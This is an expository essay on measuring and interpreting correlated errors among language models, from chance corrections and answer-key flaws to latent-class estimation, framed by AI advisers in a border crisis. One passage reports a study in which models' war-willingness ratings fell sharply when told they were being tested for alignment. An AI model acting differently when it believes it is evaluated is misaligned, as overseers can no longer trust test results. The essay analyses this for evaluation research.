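Two models' errors can be correlated without any particular connection between the models, and one reason is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 40% chance of missing each of the rest, independently of the other. Each model will miss about 20 questions, and both will miss about 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8. The difference in difficulty alone then produces a phi of 0.25.

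Kohli tested this explanation by dividing the items into three groups by how much the human readers disagreed, then shuffling each model's mistakes within each group. This preserved the effect of difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, but removed any other link between the models. Average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explains only a small part of the correlation. But an item that people find easy may be hard for language models, and this test cannot distinguish that kind of difficulty from other links between the models.

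Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. The chance levels in Kim's study and in CAPA assume that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any wrong option. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and mistaken models choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Two mistaken models that choose independently will match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. That is about twice the assumed chance level of one third, and higher than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. They acknowledged that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

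In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) replaced the assumption with an estimate. They gave questions from ten sets of tests to 38 models, five times each. For each pair of models, they set the chance level from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same questions. Their measure is based on how often both models gave the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one was wrong. A score of 0 means this happened no more often than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

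The excess that remained after the correction averaged about 0.17 among the pairs whose writing was most alike and about 0.09 among the pairs whose writing differed most, as judged by how far a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. These scores are not comparable with the phi values above, because the measure leaves out questions that both models answer correctly. The correction accounts for tempting options but not for difficult questions, so models that fail on the same hard questions will still score above zero. Because the chance of matching is estimated from the other models, an average pair should not match much more often than chance. Much of the remaining excess therefore probably comes from failing on the same questions. Tieman and Markou say that their measure combines failing on the same question and choosing the same wrong answer, and that future work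 should separate the two.

A related correction concerns repeated answers from one model. It matters to an official who asks the same chatbot several times and is reassured when the answers agree. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied batches of answers to a single question in which the most common answer was wrong. They used other batches to estimate which wrong answers the model favored on that question. They then simulated votes that followed those preferences but were otherwise independent, and compared agreement in the simulated and real batches.

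For three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on mathematics problems with open answers. For five models with published parameters, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both. The remaining agreement for GPT-4.1 may be due to 53 people having collected the answers with their own prompts. A model can therefore repeat the same wrong answer 50 times because it is very likely to give that answer each time, and the later repetitions add almost no information beyond the first few.

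Neither correction shows that a tempting option is harmless. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method cannot identify the source of a preference, which could be similar training text. If nearly all models interpret a large exercise as cover for an attack, the chance level will rise under Tieman and Markou's method, and the measured excess agreement for any particular pair will fall. That result is right for judging whether two models are unusually alike, but State B's adviser and State A's would still both make the mistake, and learning that most other models make it too would not help State B.

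### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures treat the answer key as correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and found, as later studies did, that models chose the same wrong options far more often than they would by picking at random. Agreement was strongest on seven questions, where at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. On six of those seven, the models' answer was defensible because either the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

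Errors in the answer key distort measures of correlated error more as models improve. If two flawless models are tested against a key with 5 wrong entries out of 100, both will be marked wrong on the same 5 questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, phi, error consistency and agreement when both are wrong will all equal 1, their maximum. Key errors probably explain little of the apparent trend in the 2025 studies for more accurate models to make more similar mistakes, because many of those models missed a large share of the questions and key errors would have made up a small part of their mistakes. For models that score close to 100%, key errors could make up most of the remaining mistakes.

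In a similar case, Fortuna and Bertalanič tested models on numerical estimates, using one set of questions from a science competition whose answer key recorded only the power of ten. If the right answer was 3,000, the key listed 1,000, so every model that answered correctly appeared to have overshot by the same amount. They also audited the key for their main set and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so most of the correlation in that study must have had another cause.

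A short derivation shows what a faulty yardstick does in general. For each question, let b1 and b2 be the two models' departures from the right answer, and let u be the yardstick error, the yardstick minus the right answer. The tester cannot see b1 or b2, only the residuals b1 − u and b2 − u. The same u appears in both. The covariance between the residuals, which is the correlation before dividing by the standard deviations, is

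Cov(b1, b2) − Cov(b1, u) − Cov(b2, u) + Var(u)

Only the first term measures a shared mistake. The two middle terms depend on whether the yardstick tends to err in the same direction as the models. The last term is the variance of the yardstick's error, which is never negative and so makes the models look more alike than they are.

Outcomes are a very noisy measure of probabilities, so scoring two models against them can make independent errors look correlated. For example, a tester might have many crisis files, each of which warrants a 20% chance of attack. Two models' estimates scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their errors are independent of each other and of how events turn out. The tester scores each estimate against the outcome, recorded as 1 for an attack and 0 for none. The outcome differs from the warranted probability by +0.8 in a fifth of the cases and −0.2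 in the rest, a variance of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Each model's own errors add a variance of just 0.01. The residuals, or differences between outcomes and estimates, therefore have a covariance of 0.16 and a variance of 0.17, which gives a correlation of 0.16 / 0.17 = 0.94.

When an attack comes, both models' forecasts look far too low, because both were near 20%. When none comes, both usually look a little too high. The residuals therefore correlate at 0.94 even with no shared mistake, and they would have correlated at 1 if the models' departures had been perfectly correlated. This 0.94 reflects the unpredictability of events and is not evidence of a common fault.

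Outcomes are more useful for finding an average bias, because the yardstick errors of +0.8 and −0.2 cancel out over many crises. If both models had forecast a 70% chance of attack on average and attacks had followed in 20% of cases, the tester could conclude that both overestimate the danger, as long as there were many crises and the forecasts had not affected the outcomes.

### When the yardstick shares the mistake

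The middle terms of the formula can completely hide a shared mistake. Suppose an expert panel provides the reference answers, and the panel and both models misread the same signals. Some files lead all three to overrate the chance of attack, and others lead them to underrate it. This shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each model also has independent scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05. The models' departures from the true answers correlate at 0.01 / 0.0125 = 0.8. Scored against the panel, however, their measured covariance is 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0, because subtracting the panel's answer removes the shared error and leaves only the models' independent scatter.

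Kim and colleagues saw this happen when they graded language models using a strong model's answers as the key, then compared the scores with the true ones. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

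Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and those of a larger Meta model correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

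## Why models agree: truth, shared evidence, shared values and shared mistakes

Most crisis questions have no answer key at all, so people often reason from agreement alone. Suppose State B's officials give the border file to ten models. Nine advise a public warning, while the officials themselves are split among four options. One official might argue as follows:

1. The models agree far more than chance would produce.
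2. Well-informed people disagree about questions like this one.
3. If the evidence settled the matter, informed people would agree too, so something else must be making the models agree.
4. The models therefore share a mistake.

The first two statements are often true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### Testing the argument

Whether models agree more often than chance depends on how chance is defined. Two models picking at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, but any two advisers who had read the file should do better than that. Agreement between people is a more useful comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured how similar answers to the same prompts were in 13 languages, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers from two different models averaged 0.750, and answers from two people averaged 0.657. People's answers were more alike than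 models' answers only in Basque.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared 18 models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes. The models ranked each page's sentences by importance. When each reader or model chose 14 sentences from a typical page of 70, two readers shared about 4 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost 9. After subtracting the overlap that arises because everyone favors sentences in certain positions, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers. The exact multiple depends on the method, because the models were following an instruction and the readers were not. Treating the models' choices more like the readers' halved the gap for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

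These models agreed much more than people do, but there is no single correct list of important sentences, so a tester could not identify any mistake. Unusually high agreement alone therefore does not establish a shared error.

Disagreement among people proves less than the official thinks. If six officials say that State A intends to attack and four say it does not, at least four are wrong, but we learn nothing about the models from this. Officials may disagree because they attended different briefings or because their ministries want different budgets. The measured amount of human disagreement also depends on how researchers count it. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) studied 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. Either 24% or 57% of the groups reached full consensus, depending on whether Shao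 counted members who never spoke.

Shao then replayed the discussions with copies of a DeepSeek model, each starting from one real participant's answer. In the model's reasoning mode, 96% of the simulated groups reached full consensus on the original puzzle: 84% of all groups agreed on the right answer and 12% on a wrong one. Shao then replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words but kept the logic the same. Consensus rose slightly, to 98.7%, but 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Copies of one model in conversation are not a good stand-in for two governments' separate advisers, but the experiment shows that nearly the same rate of agreement can accompany mostly right answers or mostly wrong ones.

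People can infer too much from agreement even when the answers are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 resolved forecasting questions. It suggested overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures as causes. But it measured errors against outcomes, which can make independent mistakes look strongly correlated, as in the earlier example of 20% forecasts. This probably explains some of the reported correlation.

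### Where agreement can come from

The nine models may agree because their answer is right. If the file shows field hospitals, bridging equipment and canceled leave, competent advisers will all forecast a crossing.

Models may also agree because they use the same evidence, good or bad. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) derived how strongly two human experts' judgments should correlate if each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues and adds random noise. The correlation rises with the number of cues, the correlation among the cues, and the similarity of the two experts' weights. It falls with more noise or more uneven weights. The correlation among the cues usually has the most influence.

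For example, suppose one adviser bases three-quarters of each threat estimate on satellite images and a quarter on intercepted radio traffic, and another adviser does the reverse. Assume that the two kinds of evidence vary equally and that neither adviser adds noise. If the images and the radio traffic correlate at r, the advisers' estimates correlate at

(0.375 + 0.625r) / (0.625 + 0.375r)

If the two sources of evidence are unrelated (r = 0), the correlation between two advisers' estimates is 0.6. If r is 0.8, because real troop movements show up in both sources, the correlation is about 0.95. The advisers would then give almost the same estimates despite having opposite priorities.

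Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 baseball enthusiasts, who judged players' worth from statistics without seeing their names. Across four groups with different statistics, the model predicted average correlations from 0.60 to 0.92, and the observed averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.88, in the predicted order. Two people who both track the truth must partly agree, but in the cases they calculated, experts agreed well beyond the minimum that accuracy requires. These correlations are between opinions, not errors, and they suggest that two models given the same file will agree strongly even if they share no flaws.

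Models may also agree because they learned from the same texts. Publishers prefer books about exercises that concealed an invasion to books about exercises that ended on schedule, so models that learned from such books might all overrate the danger of exercises. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for errors about writing systems. Four models from different companies knew different scripts well but misjudged the same features of writing systems, which the study attributes to the web text that all four learned from. The explanation is plausible, but the models have other things in common, and the study did not retrain any of them on different text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country. That is evidence against explanations based on national differences in training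 text, but not against the explanation that developers everywhere use some of the same text.

Training may have given the models the same cautious default. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a leader deciding whether to start a war and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values," the average fell to 7.3, and every model's own average fell. The ratings also became much more alike, with their standard deviation dropping from 20.3 to 9.2, although the models had received no new facts about the war.

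This experiment does not show which training produced the reaction. Reluctance to start a war is not necessarily an error, because State B may want an adviser with that value. But it would be an evidential error if the same caution made a model understate the chance that State A will attack.

Models may also agree because the user gives them the same goal. If both advisers are told to put avoiding war above almost everything else, they may both recommend waiting, and if both are told to hold the border province, they may both recommend reinforcements. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, a model kept 91% of its agreement with its own earlier choices when the instruction was reworded, but only 39% when the goal changed from picking important sentences to predicting what a reader would mark. Some of that drop may be because the model was worse at the new task.

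Finally, one option may dominate the others, meaning it serves almost any reasonable goal better. If State B can surrender the province, launch a nuclear strike or reinforce its border posts, nearly every adviser will choose reinforcement, and their agreement will mostly reflect how the tester wrote the options. Dominant options may partly explain why the models that Jensen and colleagues tested were most alike on questions about nuclear proliferation and least alike on escalation.

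### The forged satellite image

Suppose State B and an ally each consult a different model about whether the brigades will cross the border, and a third government has planted a forged satellite image of field hospitals and bridging equipment near the border in the file they share. The image has no visible flaws, and nothing else in the file contradicts it. Both models weigh it as a careful analyst would and predict that the brigades will cross, but the brigades finish their exercise and go home.

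Both forecasts were wrong about the outcome, but neither is an evidential error, because the file supported both. Whether a tester should count this as correlated error depends on the purpose of the count.

State B's defense minister may want to know how often a second opinion would catch a bad forecast. For that purpose, this case counts as a joint error, because the ally's model gave no protection. The minister should look at the joint error rate, measured as how often both models' forecasts fail to match the outcome. The remedy would be a different source of evidence, such as a reconnaissance flight, rather than a third model reading the same file.

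A procurement officer who wants to know whether the two models reason badly in the same way should leave the case out, because replacing either model with a more careful one would have changed nothing. The officer should compare the answers with what the file supported, and count the case only if both models overlooked evidence in the file, such as shadows in the image that pointed in two directions.

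For someone who studies escalation, the belief itself matters most. If the forger had also sent State A an image of State B preparing to strike, each side might have mobilized against the other. Two outcome misses, each reached by sound reasoning, would then have started the same spiral as biased advice on both sides.

Adding more careful models cannot correct for misleading evidence. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that jurors usually respond to shared evidence and not directly to the truth. They proved that the majority's chance of being right then approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If one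 crisis file in 20 contained a forgery good enough to mislead careful readers, a thousand careful models would still be wrong about that file.

### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

Other officials might instead treat nine matching answers as strong evidence for a warning, as people are prone to do. *Majority rules*, a review of experiments, found that participants consistently failed to allow for correlations between their informants' opinions, even when researchers told them about the correlations.

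In mathematics, agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a panel of four models from different developers (Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi) solve the same problems separately. On 500 problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and these unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. On 30 harder competition problems, Liu had one model write 12 solutions to each. Picking the solution that matched the panel's majority gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for picking the model's own most common answer.

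*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion. The study gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one or two models missed, it overstates how often large groups chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without the answer key would not know which model to believe.

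One reason for the difference is the number of available wrong answers. A mathematics problem with an open answer has a huge number, so mistaken models seldom give the same one. A question with four options has only three, and one is often more tempting. Liu calls the rate at which a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer the shared-error floor. In the simplest version of the formula, it is the chance that every model is wrong multiplied by the chance that, when wrong, they all choose the tempting answer. Suppose all four models in a panel are wrong together on 20% of questions. If each mistaken model has a 50% chance of choosing the tempting answer, the floor is 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or about 1%. If the chance is 90%, the floor is 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 13%.

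Liu's own results show the same contrast. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Some of the mistakes came from a tendency all the models shared, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks usually use.

The two studies also compared voting with different alternatives. Liu mainly compared a panel's vote with repeated answers from one model, whereas Manrique and colleagues compared it with the best of 15 models, whose scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Weak models can outvote strong ones in a panel that uneven, and Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member in such cases. The 15 models averaged about 74.6% on Colombian law, almost 10 points below the vote, which beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that majority voting does not help. It helps a user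 who does not know which model is best, and State B is in that position when judging State A's intentions.

State B also cannot assume that the best model on one task will be best on another. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared single models with the consensus of groups that mixed three companies' models. Google's model alone was more accurate than the consensus in one experiment, and Anthropic's was in another.

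Unanimous answers were usually right, even on Colombian law. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on 5, so at least 95% of unanimous answers were right, even if the models chose the same wrong option on all 5. But the models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions. Some of the questions that almost every model missed depended on a document that the models had not received or on a ruling issued after their training. A panel of crisis advisers could all be wrong for the same reason if State B left a key report out of the file.

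Agreement is a weaker sign of correctness on many crisis questions than in either study. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, studied models that read the same data from differently drawn charts, and showed that agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are. It guarantees a correct answer only when wrong answers are scattered. If no wrong answer can account for more than half of the mistakes, then an answer that a model gives more than half the time must be right. No level of agreement is enough when one wrong answer can account for all the mistakes, as with "Does State A intend to attack?", which has only one wrong answer.

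Agreement among repeated answers from a single model deserves still less trust. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of trials on graduate-level science questions. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those trials.

Unanimity can count against a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (2016) analyzed witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If a line-up has a small chance of being biased, a long enough run of identical choices makes bias the more likely explanation, because witnesses at a fair line-up would sometimes disagree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

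The same arithmetic applies to advisers. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of happening, and each adviser independently raises the alarm 80% of the time when an attack is coming and 30% of the time when it is not. Suppose also a 1% chance that a shared fault makes them all raise the alarm whether or not an attack is coming. If five out of five advisers raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 96%. If 20 out of 20 do, it falls to about 68%, because 20 independent advisers would rarely be unanimous even before a real attack. This result assumes that the advisers would normally disagree sometimes. Unanimity is not suspicious when the evidence is so clear that nearly all of them should raise the alarm.

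### What low spread shows, and how to separate its sources

An unusually narrow spread of answers shows that a panel lacks diversity on that question, so State B should not treat the range of the models' answers as the range of reasonable views. If ten models all put the chance of a crossing between 68% and 72%, the uncertainty about the warranted figure may be much wider than four points. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) used nine American and Chinese models to rate political positions, and it treats the diversity of even this mixed panel as something to test.

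A tester can learn more about the cause of agreement by changing one thing at a time and asking again.

| Possible source | What the tester changes | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Removes one report, or gives each model a file from different sources | All the answers shift when the report goes, or they diverge when the files differ |
| Shared texts | Replaces real countries and weapons with invented ones but keeps the logic | The models agree less, or agree on a different answer |
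| Cautious default | Varies the danger in the file, and adds or removes a sentence about testing | Answers respond more to the sentence than to the danger |
| Shared goal | Changes the stated goal but keeps the file | The recommendations change together |
| Dominant option | Replaces weak options with serious alternatives | Agreement falls |
| Order of the options | Moves each option to a different letter | Answers follow the letter |

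Shared mistakes are a nuisance that can look like a shared belief. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options on a test given to 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and that pattern depended on a single small model.

These changes can rule out several explanations for the models' agreement. But suppose the nine models still advise a warning after the tester has replaced the file's sources, the countries' names, the goal and the other options. They may have learned something true about how governments respond to warnings, or they may all have learned the same false generalization from the same texts, and their answers alone cannot establish which.

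## What agreement can establish without an answer key

Suppose State B has files on 100 past confrontations and asks two models to judge, yes or no, whether the neighboring state intended to attack in each one. Nobody knows the right answers. The models give the same answer on 90 files and opposite answers on 10. Let J be the number of files on which both are wrong.

| How the models answered | Files | Errors the two make between them |
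|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers | 10 | 10 |
| Same answer, and it is right | 90 − J | 0 |
| Same answer, and it is wrong | J | 2J |
| Total | 100 | 10 + 2J |

When the models split, one answers yes and the other no, so exactly one is wrong. The 10 splits therefore guarantee at least 10 errors between the two models, and at least one model must be wrong on 5 or more files. Any number of the 90 matching answers could be wrong, so J can be any whole number from 0 to 90.

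*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases an evaluation method on this asymmetry. Two experts who disagree cannot both have perfect scores, but two who agree on everything could both have any score from 0 to 100. Disagreement can therefore trigger an alarm without an answer key. Suppose State B requires each model to be right on at least 96 of the 100 files. Two models that met this standard would make at most 8 errors in total, so they could split on at most 8 files. Ten splits show that at least one model has missed the standard, though not which one. If the models had made the same 60 mistakes and never split, the alarm would not have gone off.

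State B might ask a third model to settle the ten disagreements, but someone would then have to check that model, and so on. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this an infinite monitoring chain. The alarm also works only for questions with one right answer, which rules out many questions about what State B should do.

Agreement establishes that the two models have similar error totals. The models disagree on ten files, and only on those files can one be right where the other is wrong, so their error totals differ by at most ten. If State B had good reason to believe that one model was wrong on no more than 15 files, it could infer that the other was wrong on no more than 25.

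### When the error totals are known

A tester who knows how many mistakes each model made can calculate J. If the models make E1 and E2 errors and split on D questions, then

J = (E1 + E2 − D) / 2

In the earlier example with an answer key, each model missed 20 of 100 questions and they disagreed on 16, which gives J = (20 + 20 − 16) / 2 = 12. The tester needs to know only the two error totals, not which answers were wrong.

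Without the totals, the same ten splits are compatible with very different amounts of correlated error. The table assumes the two models are equally accurate.

| Files each model gets wrong | J | J expected from independent errors | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 10 | 2.25 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 45 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 95 | 90 | 90.25 | −0.05 |

Every row produces 90 matching answers. An official who sees only those answers cannot tell whether the two advisers are excellent and make unrelated errors, or are no more accurate than a coin flip and nearly always give the same answer.

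With more than two options, the number of files on which both models are wrong can remain uncertain even when each model's error total is known. Suppose the models must judge whether a neighboring state was preparing an invasion, an exercise, a coup or a withdrawal. When they split, both may be wrong. If this happens on K of the splits, the number of files on which both are wrong rises to (E1 + E2 − D + K) / 2, where E1 and E2 are the error totals and D is the number of splits. With 15 errors each and ten splits, both could be wrong on as few as 10 files or as many as 15, and they give the same wrong answer on between 5 and 10. The tester can narrow these ranges only by learning how many of the splits contain a right answer.

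### Why more files would not help

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that a larger archive would not reveal the error rates to State B if no limit is assumed on how the models' errors depend on one another. Their result concerns θ, the share of questions whose true answer is yes. In State B's archive, θ is the share of files in which the neighbor intended to attack.

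Let p(u) be the share of files that receive a particular pattern of answers u, such as "both models say yes." Let q1(u) be that pattern's share among the files where the truth is yes, and q0(u) its share where the truth is no. The overall share is a weighted average of the two:

p(u) = (1 − θ) q0(u) + θ q1(u)

State B can observe p but neither q0 nor q1. Nothing in the answers rules out the possibility that q0 and q1 are both equal to p, and then

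(1 − θ) p(u) + θ p(u) = p(u)

for every θ from 0 to 1, which completes the proof. In words, the models might produce the same mix of answers whether or not an attack was coming. Their answers would then fit an archive full of planned attacks as well as one with none.

Chen and colleagues show that assuming a planned attack never makes a "yes" less likely doesn't help, because q0 and q1 could still be equal. Assuming that real models are better than useless by some unstated amount hardly helps either, since the amount could be tiny. Collecting more files only makes the estimate of p more precise. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method always reports a single range for θ, and that range must contain the true value 95% of the time whatever the truth is, the method must report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, however many files it uses.

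Even knowing θ would not be enough to determine J. Suppose both models say yes in 45 cases, both say no in 45, and they split on 10. A defector then proves that the neighbor intended to attack in exactly 50 of the 100 cases, without saying which. If those 50 are the 45 where both models said yes and 5 of the splits, J is 0. If they are the 45 where both said no and 5 of the splits, J is 90. J could also be any whole number in between.

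### Recovering error rates by assuming independence

Doctors have long faced a similar problem, because a patient's true condition is often unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate several observers' error rates without knowing the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority's. It calculates each observer's error rates against that guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who appear more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because it treats the truth as a hidden category to be inferred from the pattern of answers.

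The standard version relies on conditional independence, the assumption that once the true answer is fixed, one observer's error reveals nothing about another's. A simple case shows how much this assumption accomplishes. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, each err at the same rate whether the truth is yes or no. Give each model a skill score of 1 − 2e, where e is its error rate, so that a perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. If two models err independently and agree on a share A of questions, then

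2A − 1 = (skill of one) × (skill of the other)

Three models form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown skills. If every pair agrees on 68% of questions, the product of any two models' skills is 0.36, so the tester can calculate from agreement alone that each model's skill is 0.6 and its error rate is 20%. The only other assumption is that the models are right more than half the time, because three models that were each wrong 80% of the time would agree just as often.

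Two models are too few even with this assumption. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, points out that two sets of yes-or-no answers provide three independent numbers, while the general model has five unknowns: the true share of yes answers and two error rates for each rater. Spencer cites a study that tried to estimate how often judges and juries reached the wrong verdict in 411 American trials for burglary and car theft. To make up for the missing data, the researchers assumed that error rates were the same for both crimes. They estimated that judges never favored convicting an innocent defendant, but that estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points.

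### Why language models break the assumption

Medical tests often violate conditional independence. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so two tests tend to miss the same mild ones. Tests that work by the same mechanism also tend to fail together. Some attacks are much better concealed than others, so people judging crisis files also tend to miss the same ones. A forged satellite image in a shared file also tends to lead them to the same mistake.

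Like tests that share a mechanism, language models can make the same errors. Chen and colleagues do not assume that models err independently, because developers draw on overlapping text, benchmarks and artificial training data, distill models from one another, and align them with similar methods. They reanalyzed 1,000 items that three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2) had labeled as toxic or harmless, and for which experts had settled the correct label. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic items, whereas independent errors at their individual rates would have produced about 4.5%. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless items, compared with less than 0.3% if their errors had been independent. By these figures, about one in five unanimous labels was wrong.

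Even when each model's accuracy is known, a method that assumes the models err independently can favor the less likely answer to a question. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which two of three models share training data and prompts and so tend to agree, even on mistakes. A calculation that uses the correct error rates but assumes independence counts the similar pair as two separate pieces of evidence. It then favors the opposite answer from a calculation that accounts for the dependence.

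### What happens when the assumption fails

Suppose X, Y and Z are each still wrong on 20% of questions, but X and Y are now wrong together on 12%. X and Y therefore agree on 84% of questions, and Z, whose errors are still independent of theirs, agrees with each of them on 68%. A tester who assumes all three make independent errors and solves the equations will get the following results.

| | True figure | Tester's estimate |
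|---|---|---|
| Error rate of X | 20% | 8.8% |
| Error rate of Y | 20% | 8.8% |
| Error rate of Z | 20% | 28.2% |
| Share of questions on which X and Y are both wrong | 12% | 0.8% |

The tester mistakes the extra agreement between X and Y for accuracy and concludes that Z, the only possible check on the others, is the worst of the three. The tester cannot detect this mistake from the agreement rates, because the estimates reproduce all three exactly. The procedure is circular because the tester wanted to know how strongly the errors of X and Y were correlated, but got the estimates by assuming those errors were uncorrelated.

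Medical statisticians have found the same distortion in simulated data, where they know the true answers. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, generated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick patients. They analyzed the data as if all four tests were independent. This typically overstated the two correlated tests' ability to detect the disease by about 9 percentage points and tended to understate how well the other two identified healthy patients.

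Of the standard checks for correlated tests, the most common flagged the correlated pair in only 12.1% of data sets and flagged the two independent tests in 64.9%. The analysis had adjusted its estimated error rates to fit the pair that agreed most, so the misfit appeared elsewhere. The check worked in some cases where the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones, but a tester would need to know the models' accuracy to recognize such a case.

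Spencer describes a similar result with real patients, using data on three hearing tests for 666 people whose true condition a better examination had established. A latent-class analysis that ignored the better examination estimated that the first test gave false alarms for 12.9% of people with normal hearing, but the true figure was 40.1%. It estimated the test's rate of missed cases at 15.9%, but the true figure was 33.6%. Spencer shows that such underestimates are normal under fairly broad conditions. The latent classes are whatever division of the cases best accounts for the tests' agreement, and tests usually match that division better than they match the truth.

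This is a serious problem for crisis files. The models' agreement may best fit a division between files that look like preparations for an attack and files that do not. A tester who treated this division as the truth would find few errors, even if every neighbor whose file looked alarming was bluffing. Spencer describes a similar problem with trials. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution could not prove it, the correct verdict is "guilty" in one sense and "not guilty" in another, and a statistical analysis of verdicts cannot determine which sense the researcher meant.

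Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the assumption on language models. They asked seven fairly small models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item, and collected 52,500 judgments under 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. They then compared the estimates from a latent-class model with people's labels. The 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the true rate in any of the 42 settings. The estimated sum of the two error rates (accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones) was too low in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points. The language models tended to give the same verdict all ten times, right or wrong, and the latent-class model treated this consistency as accuracy. Repeated answers from one model are probably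 more alike than answers from different models, so the distortion could be smaller for a mixed panel.

### Allowing for correlation

Zhang and Martinez built correlation into the analysis by adding one number for how strongly a model's repeated answers to an item resemble each other. On the easier of their two question sets, the ranges for accepting wrong answers then contained the true figure in 90% of settings. But the new analysis still underestimated the total error in 26 of the 42 settings.

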